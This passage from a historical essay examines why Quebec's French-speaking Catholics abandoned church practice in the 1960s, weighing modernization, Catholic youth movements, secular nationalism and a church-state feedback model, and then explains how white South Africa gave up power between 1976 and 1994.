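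It began to weaken after 2001. By 2008 the share of newborns baptised had fallen to 55.6 per cent, a larger drop in seven years than in the previous 33. The last two figures for declared religion, from a Statistics Canada release reprinted by Catholic News World (2022), show a drop of 21 points in a decade. Part of that drop may be due to a change in the census form. CHEK News reported that the 2021 census linked to a list of 200 example denominations for people to consult before writing in their religion, and changes like this make censuses harder to compare. But baptisms also fell, and in the 2010 survey only 59.4 per cent of the youngest adult generation called themselves Catholic. Immigration explains only some of that, because the figure was still just 65.2 per cent among those born in Canada who had grown up speaking French. The census asks about religion only once a decade, according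 to Statistics Canada's *Losing Our Religion?*, so the next figure is due in 2031.

### French-speaking Catholics in other provinces

Church attendance fell much faster among Catholics in Quebec than among those in the rest of Canada. In Bibby's surveys, the share attending at least monthly fell from 51 per cent in 1975 to 24 per cent in 2005 in Quebec, and from 62 to 53 per cent elsewhere in the country. In the 1960s the Second Vatican Council replaced the Latin Mass and the Pope condemned the pill, but these changes affected Catholics everywhere, so they cannot fully explain the steeper decline in Quebec.

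Those Catholics mostly spoke English or had come from elsewhere, so French speakers make a fairer comparison. Tremblay-Auger combined 80 polls taken between 1953 and 2005 and found that Quebec went from the most religious province to the least in under two decades. The reversal also appears among French-speaking Catholics alone, though some of the samples outside Quebec have fewer than 100 people. Meunier and colleagues found that in 2010 a quarter of French-speaking Catholics in western Canada still attended church weekly, about double the rate for Catholics in Quebec. Rates in Ontario and the Atlantic provinces were also well above Quebec's.

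The gap may partly reflect timing. Between 1985 and 2010, practice fell among French-speaking Catholics in every region, and sharply in the Atlantic provinces. The youngest adult generation there made up almost 30 per cent of French-speaking Catholics in 2010 but only 1.2 per cent of those who attended Mass every week. Acadian churches could be nearly as empty as Quebec's once the older worshippers die. Quebec would then be unusual for how early and suddenly its Catholics left, rather than for their leaving.

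### Whether it was a break

Quebec's break from its founding values is clearest in its institutions. In 1959 priests and nuns ran the schools, the hospitals and much of welfare, and by 1970 the government ran them. The law changed over the same years, except that school boards kept their religious labels long after a ministry took charge of them.

Religious practice also passes the test, since churchgoing fell most between 1965 and 1975. Belief is harder to judge. According to Tremblay-Auger, belief in Hell fell by almost 70 per cent in 15 years, and even regular churchgoers came to ignore the church on sex and marriage. But in 2005, 89 per cent of the Quebec Catholics who rarely went to Mass still believed in God. The belief Quebecers gave up was that the clergy could tell them how to live, and the old order had depended on it.

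Quebec changed least in the background of the people who governed it. Duplessis and Lesage were both French-speaking Catholics, and so were most of the officials who replaced the priests and nuns. Power passed from the clergy to lay people of the same group, not to a group that had been shut out of politics under the old order.

Quebec's law, institutions, and religious practice and belief all changed within about 15 years, which is enough to count as a break. The change ended Bourget's century-old order, but most Quebecers kept an older inheritance, Catholicism itself, for another generation.

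## Why Quebec changed

Churchgoing has fallen in most rich countries since 1960, but the speed of Quebec's decline needs a special explanation, as does the fact that French-speaking Catholics in other provinces left the Church much more slowly. Historians and social scientists have offered four main explanations, which differ mostly over what started the decline.

### Cities, salaries and the economic catch-up

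The most familiar explanation is that Quebec became modern. Farm families moved to the cities, television reached Montreal in 1952, and a church tied to the rural parish lost influence. *French-Canadian Catholicism* (Behiels 2007) traces one version of this explanation to historians such as Paul-André Linteau and René Durocher, who began publishing a new survey of Quebec's history in 1979. They thought the church had defended a declining rural way of life and could not stop North American capitalism. In their view, the reforms of the 1960s only completed a process that had started soon after Confederation in 1867.

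A narrower version of this explanation is that Quebec changed because its new graduates had limited job prospects. In the 1940s and 1950s the social science faculties at Laval and Montreal, both Catholic universities, trained what Behiels calls "a new middle class of specialists", who were increasingly secular and wanted to modernise the province. But priests, nuns and brothers held many of the posts these graduates might have filled. According to Palard, in 1960 the church supplied half the staff of Quebec's primary and secondary schools and more than 90 per cent of the staff of its classical colleges, which prepared pupils for university. Private business offered few alternatives, because English speakers owned most of the large firms and ran them in English.

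A larger provincial government would need French-speaking managers, and after 1960 it hired them. Geloso and Reilly (2022), in *Did the 'Quiet Revolution' Really Change Anything?*, mention the nationalised power industry and the Caisse de dépôt, a new public investment fund, as places where French speakers got senior posts. The prospect of these jobs helps explain why reform took the form of a state takeover. It does much less to explain why people who could not expect to get one, such as retired farmers, would stop going to Mass.

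The dates are also a problem for the view that cities and industry caused the change. Quebec was already urban and industrial by the end of the 1920s, and religion was important there (Seljak 1995, *The Catholic Church's reaction to the secularization of nationalism in Quebec, 1960-1980*). *Le couple religion\urbanité* (Gauvreau 2006) reviews research on English, French and German cities and finds little support for the idea that moving to a city made workers give up religion. In England, both the middle and the working classes took part in church life in large numbers until the late 1950s. Gauvreau argues that Canada's Catholic and Protestant churches adapted well to cities before 1940. In Montreal, for example, Bourget's revival filled the churches while the city was industrialising.

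Perhaps prosperity mattered more than cities. French Quebecers had long been poor by Canadian standards. In *Rethinking Canadian Economic Growth and Development since 1900*, the economist Vincent Geloso argues that their great catch-up came before 1960 and that the Quiet Revolution did not speed it up, contrary to the usual account, which credits the reforms of the 1960s.

Geloso and Reilly tested this by constructing a "synthetic Quebec", a weighted average of other provinces. They chose the weights so that it followed the real Quebec as closely as possible between 1945 and 1960, then checked whether the two had diverged by 1975. For output per worker, the best match was about two-thirds Manitoba, with most of the rest from Ontario. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they pretended that each of the other provinces had undergone a Quiet Revolution and measured the resulting gaps.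 By that standard, the real Quebec did not differ significantly from the synthetic one after 1960 in output per worker, output per person or household income.

Schooling is harder to judge, because no mix of provinces resembled Quebec before 1960. But enrolment was clearly rising by then, from about 53 per cent of school-age children in 1945 to 73 per cent in 1959, after the province made schooling compulsory in the 1940s. The one large break was in the size of government. By 1975, public spending as a share of GDP was 4.7 percentage points higher in Quebec than in its synthetic counterpart. The published version, *Revisiting Quebec's Quiet Revolution* (Geloso and Reilly, 2025), confirms most of this with other methods, though it finds modest gains in life expectancy and completed schooling after 1960.

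An earlier catch-up does not by itself rule out modernization as a cause. The first children to benefit from compulsory schooling reached adulthood in the 1950s and 1960s, so any effect on religion could have been delayed. The stronger evidence against modernization is that churchgoing held up far better outside Quebec, even though a blend of Manitoba, Ontario and Prince Edward Island grew about as fast. Growing richer therefore cannot explain the change on its own, though it may have been necessary.

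### Young Catholics against their parents' religion

Gauvreau (2005), in *Catholic Origins of Quebec's Quiet Revolution, 1931-1970*, argues that Catholic youth movements were central to the change, and disputes the idea that secular reformers pushed aside an obsolete Catholicism. The first of these youth movements in Quebec, for young workers, dates from 1931, and another organised students. Church leaders set them up during the Depression because they feared losing the young to secular causes and hoped the movements would make Quebec more Christian.

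*Michael Gauvreau, The Catholic Origins of Quebec's Quiet Revolution, 1931-1970* (Ferretti, Lamonde and colleagues, 2007) is a debate with Gauvreau about his book that sets out the argument in detail. The Catholic Action movements reached thousands of boys and girls of all classes. They taught a version of personalism, a philosophy that prized an authentic, personally chosen faith. Members learned that their own spirituality was better than that of their parents, who supposedly went to church out of conformity. An institution that passes on a society's values usually depends on children imitating their elders, but here the church itself was teaching them not to.

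Gauvreau also describes how Catholic Action affected families and schools. It ran a marriage preparation service that promoted more equal marriages, took women's sexual satisfaction seriously and gave out information on contraception. When Pope Paul VI condemned the pill in 1968, many young people and women would no longer accept his authority over their private lives. The movements had also discredited parents as teachers of religion, so the education reformers of the early 1960s wanted schools to teach it instead. This is partly why the schools stayed officially Catholic or Protestant after the government took charge of them. Lesage's government believed it had a lot to gain from keeping the church involved in education, health and welfare.

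On this account, Quebec had two revolutions. The first, from about 1930 to 1965, was an attempt to strengthen Catholicism by modernising it. The second, the wave of individualism that spread through Western countries in the later 1960s, overwhelmed the first. Gauvreau, who had previously studied Protestantism in English Canada, thinks the Protestant churches never encouraged the young to feel superior in this way. If he is right, the difference would help explain why religion collapsed faster in Quebec than in the rest of the country.

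The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops between 1962 and 1965, was a late influence on the change in Quebec. Gauvreau argues that its reforms strengthened Catholics who looked down on popular devotion, and finished pushing the family and the parish out of their old role in passing on the faith. By 1970 some Catholics who had served the church loyally had become bitter. Gauvreau (2000), in *From Rechristianization to Contestation*, quotes Jean-Paul Gignac, who told a church commission that year that Catholicism had left his generation "strangely traumatized".

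Gauvreau's reviewers admired the book but doubted that such a small movement could have done so much. In perhaps the most serious objection, Denyse Baillargeon pointed out that Catholic Action's own leaders complained that personalism had hardly touched ordinary people, yet ordinary people were the ones who stopped going to Mass. She would give more weight to feminism, which reached women of every class in the 1960s and 1970s. Lucia Ferretti thought the reformers might only have added to the pressure on barriers that other forces were already threatening, and she noted that the council also drew many believers into new work for social justice. Behiels similarly concluded that the most radical reformers "added fuel to the fire" but did not start it.

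Gauvreau replied that the book had never claimed personalism was dominant. He also noted that conservative Catholics did not contradict the reformers for calling popular religion shallow, which suggests that much of the clergy agreed. This helps explain why the church's leaders made so little effort to defend the old devotions, but it doesn't show that their contempt drove people out of church. Yvan Lamonde raised the simpler possibility that the reformers were right, and that for many people religion had already become a social habit. Such a habit can last a long time, but only while schools, neighbours and employers expect it.

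### From a Catholic nation to a French-speaking one

Before 1960 most French Quebecers would have found it hard to separate their nationality from their religion. The clergy taught that the church had kept French Canada alive under British rule and that a French Canadian was naturally a Catholic. Seljak's thesis describes how a secular nationalism replaced this religious one in the 1960s. Supporters of the new nationalism wanted French speakers to catch up economically within Quebec, and Quebec to catch up with Ontario, which only a government could bring about. Premier Lesage called the state "l'expression politique du Canada français", the political expression of French Canada. Language, together with a government that French speakers controlled, now united the nation.

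Seljak describes several groups that stayed loyal to the old idea, including the Parti nationaliste chrétien (Christian nationalist party). But after 1972, according to Seljak, no nationalist group was still trying to give Quebec a Catholic political culture.

In France and Italy, similar changes split society into Catholic and secular camps, but Quebec's church accepted its losses with what Seljak calls "relative serenity". Seljak attributes this mainly to the Second Vatican Council, an explanation taken from the theologian Gregory Baum, who supervised Seljak's thesis. While Quebec was taking over the schools and hospitals, the Council gave up the aim of using state power to impose a Catholic monopoly and affirmed freedom of conscience and the independence of politics. Catholics could therefore criticise the old Quebec and remain in good standing with Rome, which would have been much harder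 for nineteenth-century French Catholics who supported the secular republic.

Two other developments made acceptance easier. Behiels, summarizing Seljak's *Why the Quiet Revolution was "Quiet"* (1996), lists a Catholic movement for social justice, inspired by liberation theology, and the church's quick adoption of the new nationalism. Some conservatives who had first condemned the new order accepted it by 1969. In the 1980 referendum on sovereignty, the bishops affirmed that the people of Quebec had the right to decide their future, provided that "people" included everyone regardless of race or religion. Seljak, in *The Jesuit Journal Relations, 1959-1969*, nevertheless describes a painful transition for Quebec's Jesuits, who were losing power and status at home while the council redefined the church they served.

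This account fits the contrast with French speakers elsewhere in Canada, who were minorities in provinces that English speakers governed. They had no state that could take over the church's role in protecting their language, so they had more reason to keep supporting the parish. The account also explains why nobody organised a serious counter-revolution. Seljak argues that the church had the power to decide whether the revolution would be quiet, and a hostile church could surely have made the reforms slower and the elections nastier.

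This explanation is less convincing about why people left. If language had replaced faith as the mark of belonging, we would expect Quebecers to stop calling themselves Catholic early on and stop going to church later. Instead, they kept calling themselves Catholic for about 35 years after attendance began to collapse. The bishops' restraint may also have been as much a result of the decline as a cause, since by the late 1960s they could see that many of their own people would not support them in a fight.

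### A loop between voters and institutions

The economist Benjamin Tremblay-Auger has proposed an explanation based on how closely church and state were connected. The work, which he presented at a conference and a seminar in 2024, is still preliminary. He argues that religious public institutions make people more religious, and that religious people then support policies that keep those institutions religious. This "political multiplier", as he calls it, can keep a society very religious for generations, but it also works in reverse. Once the institutions become a little more secular, so do the people, who then vote for more secular institutions. He sees Quebec's rapid decline in religion as similar to those of the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland.

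Church and state were connected in Quebec, and Duplessis publicized the connection. Palard notes that a crucifix went up above the speaker's chair in the legislature after Duplessis took office in 1936, and that in 1938 Duplessis presented an amethyst ring to the archbishop of Quebec.

Tremblay-Auger thinks two shortages weakened this system in the 1950s: the church was recruiting too few people, and the province was getting little money from Ottawa. Other sources support both points. According to Palard, recruitment to the priesthood and the religious orders had been slowing since the early 1930s, although total numbers were still growing. La Révolution tranquille dates the decline in vocations to the 1950s. Meanwhile, in Geloso and Reilly's data, public school enrolment almost doubled, from about 557,000 in 1945 to 1,043,000 in 1959. According to the same paper, federal transfers were between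 0.5 and 1 per cent of Quebec's GDP before they began to rise sharply, and close to 5 per cent by 1975, enough to cover nearly all of the extra growth in government. So the church was running short of teachers just before the province received money that could pay lay teachers.

A simple equation shows how a loop of this kind behaves:

w = 2Φ((h + Jw)/s) − 1

Here w measures how religious the society is, from −1 if everyone is secular to 1 if everyone is religious, so the religious share of the population is (1 + w)/2. People's own leanings follow a bell curve with average h and spread s. Public institutions are as religious as the voters who control them, so their character is also w, and J is the strength of their pull. A person is religious if their own leaning plus the pull of the institutions, Jw, is above zero. Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, gives the share of people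 for whom this is true. At an equilibrium, putting w into the right-hand side gives the same w back.

Suppose that h is −0.05 and s is 0.5, which are illustrative values and not estimates for Quebec. If institutions had no pull, 46 per cent of this population would be religious. With J at 0.9 and religious institutions, about 92 per cent are. Half of the believers are therefore religious only because the schools and hospitals are religious.

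The table shows what happens if the pull weakens in two equal steps and then recovers.

| Pull of institutions (J) | Religious share as J falls | Religious share as J recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The first cut lowers religiosity by nine points, which could be mistaken for ordinary drift. The second cut is no larger, but near J = 0.77 the religious equilibrium disappears. Below that point, any given level of religion produces institutions too weak to sustain it, so religion declines and the institutions become more secular, which reduces religion further until only about one person in eight is still religious.

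Restoring the pull to 0.9 lowers the religious share to about 4 per cent, because the institutions are now secular and pull people away from religion. If the pull returned to 0.9 while more than about 59 per cent were still religious, the share would climb back to 92 per cent. Once the share fell below that level, religion could recover only if people's own leanings shifted until nearly 60 per cent would be religious without any help from institutions.

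Quebec's history roughly follows the middle column down and then the last column up. The church's schools and hospitals came under strain in the 1950s. The province then rebuilt them on a larger scale, with better funding and lay staff, so public institutions probably influenced people at least as much as before, but no longer in favour of the church. The model may also explain why other provinces did not follow. With this spread of leanings, a society can have two equilibria only if J is above about 0.63. Where church and state are less entangled, religion can decline, but it doesn't collapse suddenly. This result is awkward for founder lock-in, because the mechanism that made the clerical order so stable also made its collapse so fast and so hard to undo.

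The model predicts the level at which a society will settle, but not whether the slide will take five years or fifty. It also assumes that voters and institutions change together, whereas in Quebec the institutions changed first. By 1964 the province had an education ministry and was paying for hospital care, although it extended its control over health services only gradually. In 1965 most Catholics still reported going to Mass every week. Under the model, voters that religious should have wanted to keep the old system. Either their support for church-run services had weakened well before their attendance did, or a smaller group of reformers acted before most voters wanted change. Those reformers could have included the ambitious graduates of the first explanation and the Catholic critics of the second.

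Cutting a church's ties to the state does not always make people less religious. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) studies what happened after Colombia removed the Catholic Church's constitutional privilege and brought religious freedom into its schools. Overall attendance at services did not fall, and among ethnic minorities it rose. People changed churches instead of leaving religion. Quebec's Catholics rarely switched, and even those who seldom went to Mass told pollsters they would not consider another faith. A loop may therefore end in secularism only where people see no other religion worth joining, and Tremblay-Auger's theory would need to account for that.

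The more basic difficulty is that a strong enough loop will turn almost any small shock into a collapse. The theory predicts a fast collapse, but one can explain any fast collapse afterwards by assuming that J was high.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Province-wide dates don't help much in choosing between these accounts, because too much happened at once. Tremblay-Auger observed in a Stanford GSB interview (*Benjamin Tremblay-Auger*, 2024) that the birth control pill and the Liberal government both arrived in 1960. The Second Vatican Council opened two years later. Better evidence would have to come from differences between places and people within Quebec, and Gauvreau suspects that much of it is in parish and diocesan archives.

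If modernization was the main cause, church attendance should have fallen first in the parishes where salaried work and television arrived first, regardless of who ran the local school. It should also have begun falling in the 1950s, before the government took anything over. The bishops' low figure for 1960 may be a sign that it did.

Researchers could test Gauvreau's account by comparing members of the youth movements with neighbours of the same age and schooling who never joined. If former members stopped going to Mass sooner, or raised fewer churchgoing children, the case would be much stronger. But it seems quite possible that people who had volunteered for a religious movement were the most faithful Catholics of their generation, in which case the argument would have to rest on their influence over others.

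If the new secular nationalism drew people away from the Church, its supporters should have stopped attending before people of similar age and education who kept to the old nationalism or cared little about either kind. Some of the 80 historical polls that Tremblay-Auger collected may record both how people voted and how often they went to church, which would make it possible to check. If the two groups stopped attending at the same pace, something else probably caused the decline, and secular nationalism filled the gap it left.

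If the loop explanation is right, religious practice should have held up well through the 1950s in towns where nuns owned the only hospital and brothers taught most of the boys, because those institutions sustained it. It should then have fallen further and faster than elsewhere once lay staff took over. In towns where most teachers and nurses were already lay people, practice should have declined earlier and more gently. The other three explanations give no reason to expect the most clerical towns to end up among the most secular, so that pattern in the parish records would be hard to explain without something like Tremblay-Auger's multiplier.

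## How white South Africa gave up power

Unlike Quebec's French-speaking Catholics, who changed their beliefs and stayed in charge, white South Africans lost power to people their ancestors had excluded. As far as polls can show, most of them never came to think those people should rule. But by the late 1980s, before they gave up power, many of their leaders no longer believed that a shrinking white minority could govern alone for much longer, or that they had a moral case for trying.

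### From Soweto to the 1994 election

In the early 1970s the government greatly expanded schooling for black children, but around Johannesburg it required them to learn mathematics and social science in Afrikaans, which many of them saw as the language of their oppressors. On 16 June 1976 students in Soweto, a black township near the city, demonstrated against the rule, and the protest grew into a nationwide revolt. According to du Preez in *Explaining the Miracle*, large numbers of young people then left to join the exiled African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, which the government had banned in 1960.

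P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in 1978, looked for allies who would not threaten white control. His new constitution added chambers of parliament for Indian and coloured (mixed-race) South Africans but excluded black South Africans, who made up about 70 per cent of the population. More than five hundred civic, labour and church groups formed the United Democratic Front in 1983, and from 1984 the townships were in revolt, with rent boycotts, strikes and school closures. Botha declared a partial state of emergency in 1985 and a national one in 1986.

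Many people expected Botha to use a speech in August 1985 to announce the release of Nelson Mandela, the ANC leader imprisoned since the early 1960s, but he did not. The American bank Chase Manhattan had decided two weeks earlier to stop renewing its South African loans, and other banks did the same after the speech. The United States, the Commonwealth and the European Community imposed sanctions the next year.

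In 1988 Botha told Niel Barnard, his intelligence chief, to hold secret talks with Mandela in prison about a settlement, and Barnard's team met Mandela 48 times, according to Giliomee's *Nelson Mandela and the last Afrikaner leaders* (2015). F. W. de Klerk replaced Botha in 1989. On 2 February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell, he legalised the ANC and opened the way to formal negotiations.

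White voters endorsed the negotiations in a referendum in March 1992. The ANC broke off the talks soon afterwards and organised two months of strikes and demonstrations. When de Klerk and Mandela met again in September, de Klerk agreed that a body elected by all adults would write the final constitution. The ANC won 62.65 per cent of the vote in 1994 (Southall, 2005), and the National Party won about 20 per cent.

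### What white voters agreed to

In 1988 pollsters asked whites in the Witwatersrand, the urban area around Johannesburg, to choose among five possible constitutions. Giliomee reports that 3 per cent of Afrikaners and 11 per cent of English-speaking whites chose a "single mixed parliament with the majority in control". In another poll two years earlier, 3 per cent of Afrikaners and 8 per cent of English speakers were willing to accept one parliament with one vote for every person.

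In March 1992, 68.7 per cent of white voters voted yes in de Klerk's referendum. Turnout was 87 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), so about six in ten eligible whites voted in favour. White opinion seemed to have reversed in four years.

But the two figures measure different things. The poll covered one urban area, while the referendum covered the whole country. More importantly, the referendum asked whether voters supported continuing the reforms de Klerk had begun in 1990, which aimed at a new, negotiated constitution, and did not mention majority rule. The National Party told voters that a yes vote would be a vote against majority rule, but accepted majority rule six months later. Adam and Moodley (1993), in *The Opening of the Apartheid Mind*, stressed soon after the vote that whites had agreed to share power, not to transfer it. Someone who rejected the majority option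 in 1988 could therefore have voted yes in 1992 without changing their mind.

De Klerk had promised in March 1990 to put the finished constitutional proposals to the electorate. White South Africans never got that vote, whereas Northern Ireland held one on its negotiated settlement in 1998. Giliomee thinks it extremely doubtful that a clear majority would have said yes in 1992 if they had known what was coming. The polls support him. In the middle of that year, 59 per cent of whites thought they and black South Africans had enough common values to create a democratic government. By December, after a series of attacks on whites, a third thought so.

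Some yes voters probably did expect the National Party to lose power. Within days of de Klerk's speech in 1990, Gerrit Viljoen, the minister who became his chief negotiator, said publicly that the party was not very likely to be in control in ten years' time. Voters who wanted to stop the process also had an alternative in the Conservative Party, which had split from the National Party in 1982 over sharing power with coloured and Indian people and was winning by-elections in early 1992. Most voted to let the process continue.

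Whites had also not become less afraid of majority rule. Politicsweb's *White attitudes to black majority rule in South Africa* gives the results of three surveys that asked Afrikaners what they expected under it:

| Afrikaners who agreed that under black majority rule... | 1979 | 1984 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the physical safety of whites would be threatened | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| the income and living standards of whites would suffer | 84% | 85% | 82% |
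| the language and culture of whites would be protected | 13% | 10% | 8% |

The 1984 survey had only 150 respondents, so its small differences from the others mean little. The answers hardly changed over eight years that included the worst of the township revolt.

### A shrinking minority

Whites made up about 20 per cent of South Africa's population from 1910 to 1960. By 1985 their share had fallen to 15 per cent, and demographers expected it to reach 11 per cent by 2010. Afrikaners alone were about 8 per cent of the population when de Klerk took office. In *Surrender without Defeat*, Giliomee (1997) considers the shrinking white share the feature that most sets South Africa's conflict apart from other ethnic conflicts.

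Apartheid needed a great many white people to run it. Until the middle of the twentieth century, there were enough to fill every important post in government and business. After that, employers ran short of skilled workers and began giving black workers jobs that the colour bar reserved for whites. The large department in charge of limiting migration also failed to keep black people out of the cities, although the police arrested hundreds of thousands a year for breaking the pass laws.

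The falling white share of the population explains why white rule would have become harder to maintain in any case. It is much less useful for explaining why the change came in 1990, because the share had been falling for thirty years by then and its decline was not unusual that year.

### Black workers and foreign banks

The founders' descendants depended on the labour of the people they excluded. Black workers demonstrated this in a wave of strikes in 1973, and in 1979 the government legally recognised their unions and scrapped the laws that reserved jobs for whites. It hoped the unions would stay out of politics, but they became the best-organised part of the resistance and timed strikes to put pressure on the government's negotiators. Schooling had a similar effect. In 1960 only 717 black pupils were in the top classes of the country's schools, but by the mid-1980s just over 50,000 a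 year were qualifying for university, about as many as whites. Surveys found that black people with more education were more discontented with the political system.

Investors took fright, and fixed investment fell from 26 per cent of GDP in 1983 to 16 per cent in 1991, when about 14 per cent was needed just to replace worn-out equipment. After growing by about 5 per cent a year for fifty years, the economy grew by 1.6 per cent a year between 1975 and 1991. The population grew by 3 per cent a year over the same period, and real income per person fell by about a quarter. Giliomee attributes much of this to policies meant to make whites secure, such as high tariffs, plants that made oil from coal at great expense, and rules that discouraged firms from hiring black workers.

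The banks' refusal in 1985 to renew their loans made this worse. South African borrowers relied on foreign loans that lenders normally renewed when they fell due. Now the country had to repay them in dollars, which it could get only by exporting more than it imported. Because fast growth increases imports, the government had to hold growth down. Feinstein's *Confronting the contradictions* (2005) describes the result as a chronic balance-of-payments crisis, with unemployment rising to intolerable levels. According to Barend du Plessis, then finance minister, the economy could grow by at most about 2 per cent a year, more slowly than the population.

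Trade sanctions seem to have mattered less, because exporters found new markets outside Europe and the United States, though at a cost. The economist Anton Lowenberg concluded in 1997 that apartheid collapsed because its inefficiencies had come to outweigh its benefits to whites, and that it would very likely have been abandoned without foreign sanctions. In 1999 the sociologists Kathleen Schwartzman and Kristie Taylor gave foreign pressure more credit, but they credited the financial boycott, which they ranked alongside constraints on the domestic labour market. The two accounts partly agree, since Lowenberg also thought the internal weaknesses had left the country exposed to capital flight.

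It is harder to say whether the state was running out of money, partly because du Plessis's statements support both sides. He told the former intelligence official Johan Mostert that after 1985 the choice was to persist and collapse or to plan and survive. But according to Giliomee, du Plessis had said in about 1995 that finances did not force the government to negotiate in 1990. His successor, Derek Keys, agreed in 2010, saying that the situation was serious but the economy could have gone on. Du Plessis's two statements could both be true if the collapse was some years away, in which case the banks had limited how long white rule could last but had not ended it.

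### War and the end of the Cold War

In the mid-1970s Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique, and Soviet-aligned governments took over in both. South Africa's intervention in Angola went badly after the Soviet Union flew in some 30,000 Cuban troops. From then on the government paid for war on the border as well as for police and soldiers in the townships. In 1987 it also launched Mossgas, a project to make fuel despite the oil boycott, with an expected return of minus 9 per cent. The cabinet went ahead despite a Treasury warning that the world would take the project as a sign not to expect a political settlement.

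Still, the cost of war is hard to separate from other state spending. Government consumption rose from 15 to 21 per cent of GDP, but part of the increase went to white civil servants' pay and to services for a growing black population.

The end of the Cold War affected the timing more clearly. The ANC had depended on Soviet support since the early 1960s. De Klerk later wrote that he saw the fall of the Berlin Wall as a golden opportunity, because without that support the ANC would have to moderate its demands. He could also tell white voters that the ANC was no longer a communist threat. But Barnard had been talking to Mandela for more than a year by then, so the collapse of communism in Europe cannot explain why the government began the talks.

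It also hurt de Klerk later on. Western governments no longer needed a conservative ally in Pretoria. At a critical point in the negotiations, when de Klerk was asking for something close to a minority veto, a senior American official said that minorities were entitled to safeguards but could not expect a veto.

### What the church and the Broederbond stopped believing

The Dutch Reformed Church, by far the largest Afrikaner church, had long defended apartheid on theological grounds, but it withdrew that defence in 1986. The church now held that race plays no part in the New Testament, that the Bible contains no model for race relations, and that racism is a sin. It also gave up the idea that it was one with the Afrikaner people. Giliomee takes this as the end of the belief that Afrikaners were a chosen people, which had been common among them for only about fifty years.

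In the same year the Afrikaner Broederbond, a secret society through which the government and the Afrikaner elite kept in touch, sent its members a paper called "Political Values for the Survival of the Afrikaner". The paper argued that "the greatest risk that we are taking today is not taking any risks". It said that Afrikaner survival now depended on abolishing legal discrimination, that excluding black people from politics now threatened that survival, and that the president did not have to be white.

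Unlike the church, which had changed its mind about what was right, the Broederbond had changed its mind about what would work. It still valued the preservation of Afrikaner identity but replaced the policy meant to achieve it. Prime Minister John Vorster had allowed for such a change in the late 1960s, when he called apartheid merely a means to that end and said that if better means existed, they had to be found.

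Ordinary Afrikaners' priorities seem to have been closer to the Broederbond's. When pollsters asked them in 1977 and 1992 which of their party's policies mattered most, the security of whites came first both times, with 27 per cent. Language and culture got 1 per cent in 1977 and 3 per cent in 1992.

There is some evidence of a moral change too. In 1999 the pollster Lawrence Schlemmer reviewed thirty years of surveys and found that Afrikaners had come to identify themselves more by religion and less by ethnicity or class, and to care more about living an upright life than about serving the Afrikaner community. De Klerk told Giliomee in 1990 that it would be immoral to hang on to power, and agreed in 2002 that he could have done so for at least another ten years. He made the first statement before he knew how the negotiations would end, so it is less suspect than a politician's later claim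 to have given up power out of conscience. Others were simply tired. Time's *South Africa* describes a farmer near the Zimbabwean border who had fought for 22 years, was sick of it, and thought people should have settled things around a table fifty years earlier.

So the settlers' beliefs changed enough to make them give up apartheid, but not enough to make them want majority rule. South Africa still meets the definition of a break. The law changed, and the 1996 constitution made the change permanent. By the end of 1996, ANC supporters, mostly black or Indian, were rapidly taking over the top posts in the civil service and the state broadcaster. Above all, authority now belonged to people the settlers had excluded from it for more than three hundred years. Most South Africans had presumably never believed in the ranking that kept them down, so once they could vote, the values behind the state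 could change even if very few individuals changed theirs.

### Surrender or defeat

Hardly anyone expected this in 1988. According to Giliomee, most serious analysts thought Afrikaners would bring some black allies into government and keep ruling as harshly as before, probably leading to civil war in the long run. Ken Owen, a respected liberal editor, wrote that year that unless outsiders intervened on a massive scale, he would bet on "any alliance dominated by Afrikaners". A few earlier predictions were more accurate. The historian Arnold Toynbee warned in 1959 that the larger population would eventually prevail, and Adam and Moodley argued in a 1986 book that a negotiated settlement was likely, a view scorned by people who expected a revolution.

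Giliomee calls the transfer of power "surrender without defeat". The army was intact and loyal. In 1989 the ANC's leaders told their members that they could not significantly step up the armed struggle, and in late 1992 Joe Slovo, their chief strategist, still wrote that the enemy had not been defeated. On this account, the National Party began negotiating from a position of strength, hoping to exchange its monopoly on power for a permanent share of it. It wanted a presidency that rotated among the parties and a cabinet in which the minority could block decisions, but it got neither.

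Giliomee gives several reasons why the National Party gave up power. The party could not demand special rights for whites while claiming to have broken with apartheid, which had discredited the idea of group rights. It could not ask for a territory either, because whites were not a majority in any region. The ANC dropped its plans to nationalise industry, so business no longer needed the National Party for protection. Giliomee also thinks de Klerk lacked the toughness to wait out the strikes and marches of mid-1992. De Klerk feared that a crackdown would keep the remaining sanctions in place and that a long deadlock would wreck the economy.

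Giliomee thinks another leader could have held on to power into the twenty-first century. Barnard believes Botha would have offered Mandela ten years of joint government and that Mandela might well have accepted.

Mostert rejects this in *There was no alternative to negotiations*. He was a senior official in the National Intelligence Service and briefed de Klerk and the military command in November 1989. He argues that the late 1980s were calm only because of the state of emergency, which the government could not lift without risking chaos. The head of the police had told ministers that his force was at its limit. Officials compared the country to a pot boiling over, and pressing down on the lid no longer worked. The decisive pressure came from strikes, boycotts, illegal marches and rent refusals, which hundreds of thousands of people could keep up and the army had no good way to stop. Bombs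 and guerrillas were a minor part of the pressure.

Mostert is defending his own agency's advice, and Giliomee is a critic of the deal that followed from it, so neither is neutral. Despite their contrasting titles, both think the ANC could not have beaten the army. Mostert concedes that the government could probably have lasted longer if it had faced only boycotts and other peaceful pressure.

Events after February 1990 support Mostert on one point. Protests flared up again, and political violence killed more people than it had in the 1980s, as one would expect if the emergency had been holding unrest down. But the evidence is less clear because most of the deaths came from fighting between the ANC and Inkatha, a mainly Zulu movement.

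Separating the decision to negotiate from the terms of the settlement resolves much of the disagreement. Resistance explains the decision fairly well. The uprising of 1984 to 1986 destroyed the credibility of the black councillors through whom the government had hoped to run the townships, and the government's own secret polls showed that at least 60 per cent of the population supported the ANC, so it had nobody else to negotiate with. The terms depended more on choices that de Klerk and Mandela made in 1992. Chris Heunis, Botha's minister for constitutional affairs, made the same distinction. He said that sanctions had made negotiation necessary, but that the government did not have to negotiate only about handing over power.

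Mass action strongly influenced even the terms, though, since de Klerk gave way after two months of it. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, had pointed out in 1981 that revolutionary violence can be effective without succeeding, as long as it divides the rulers over how to respond. Giliomee cites the remark with approval, and it fits his evidence better than the word "surrender" does.

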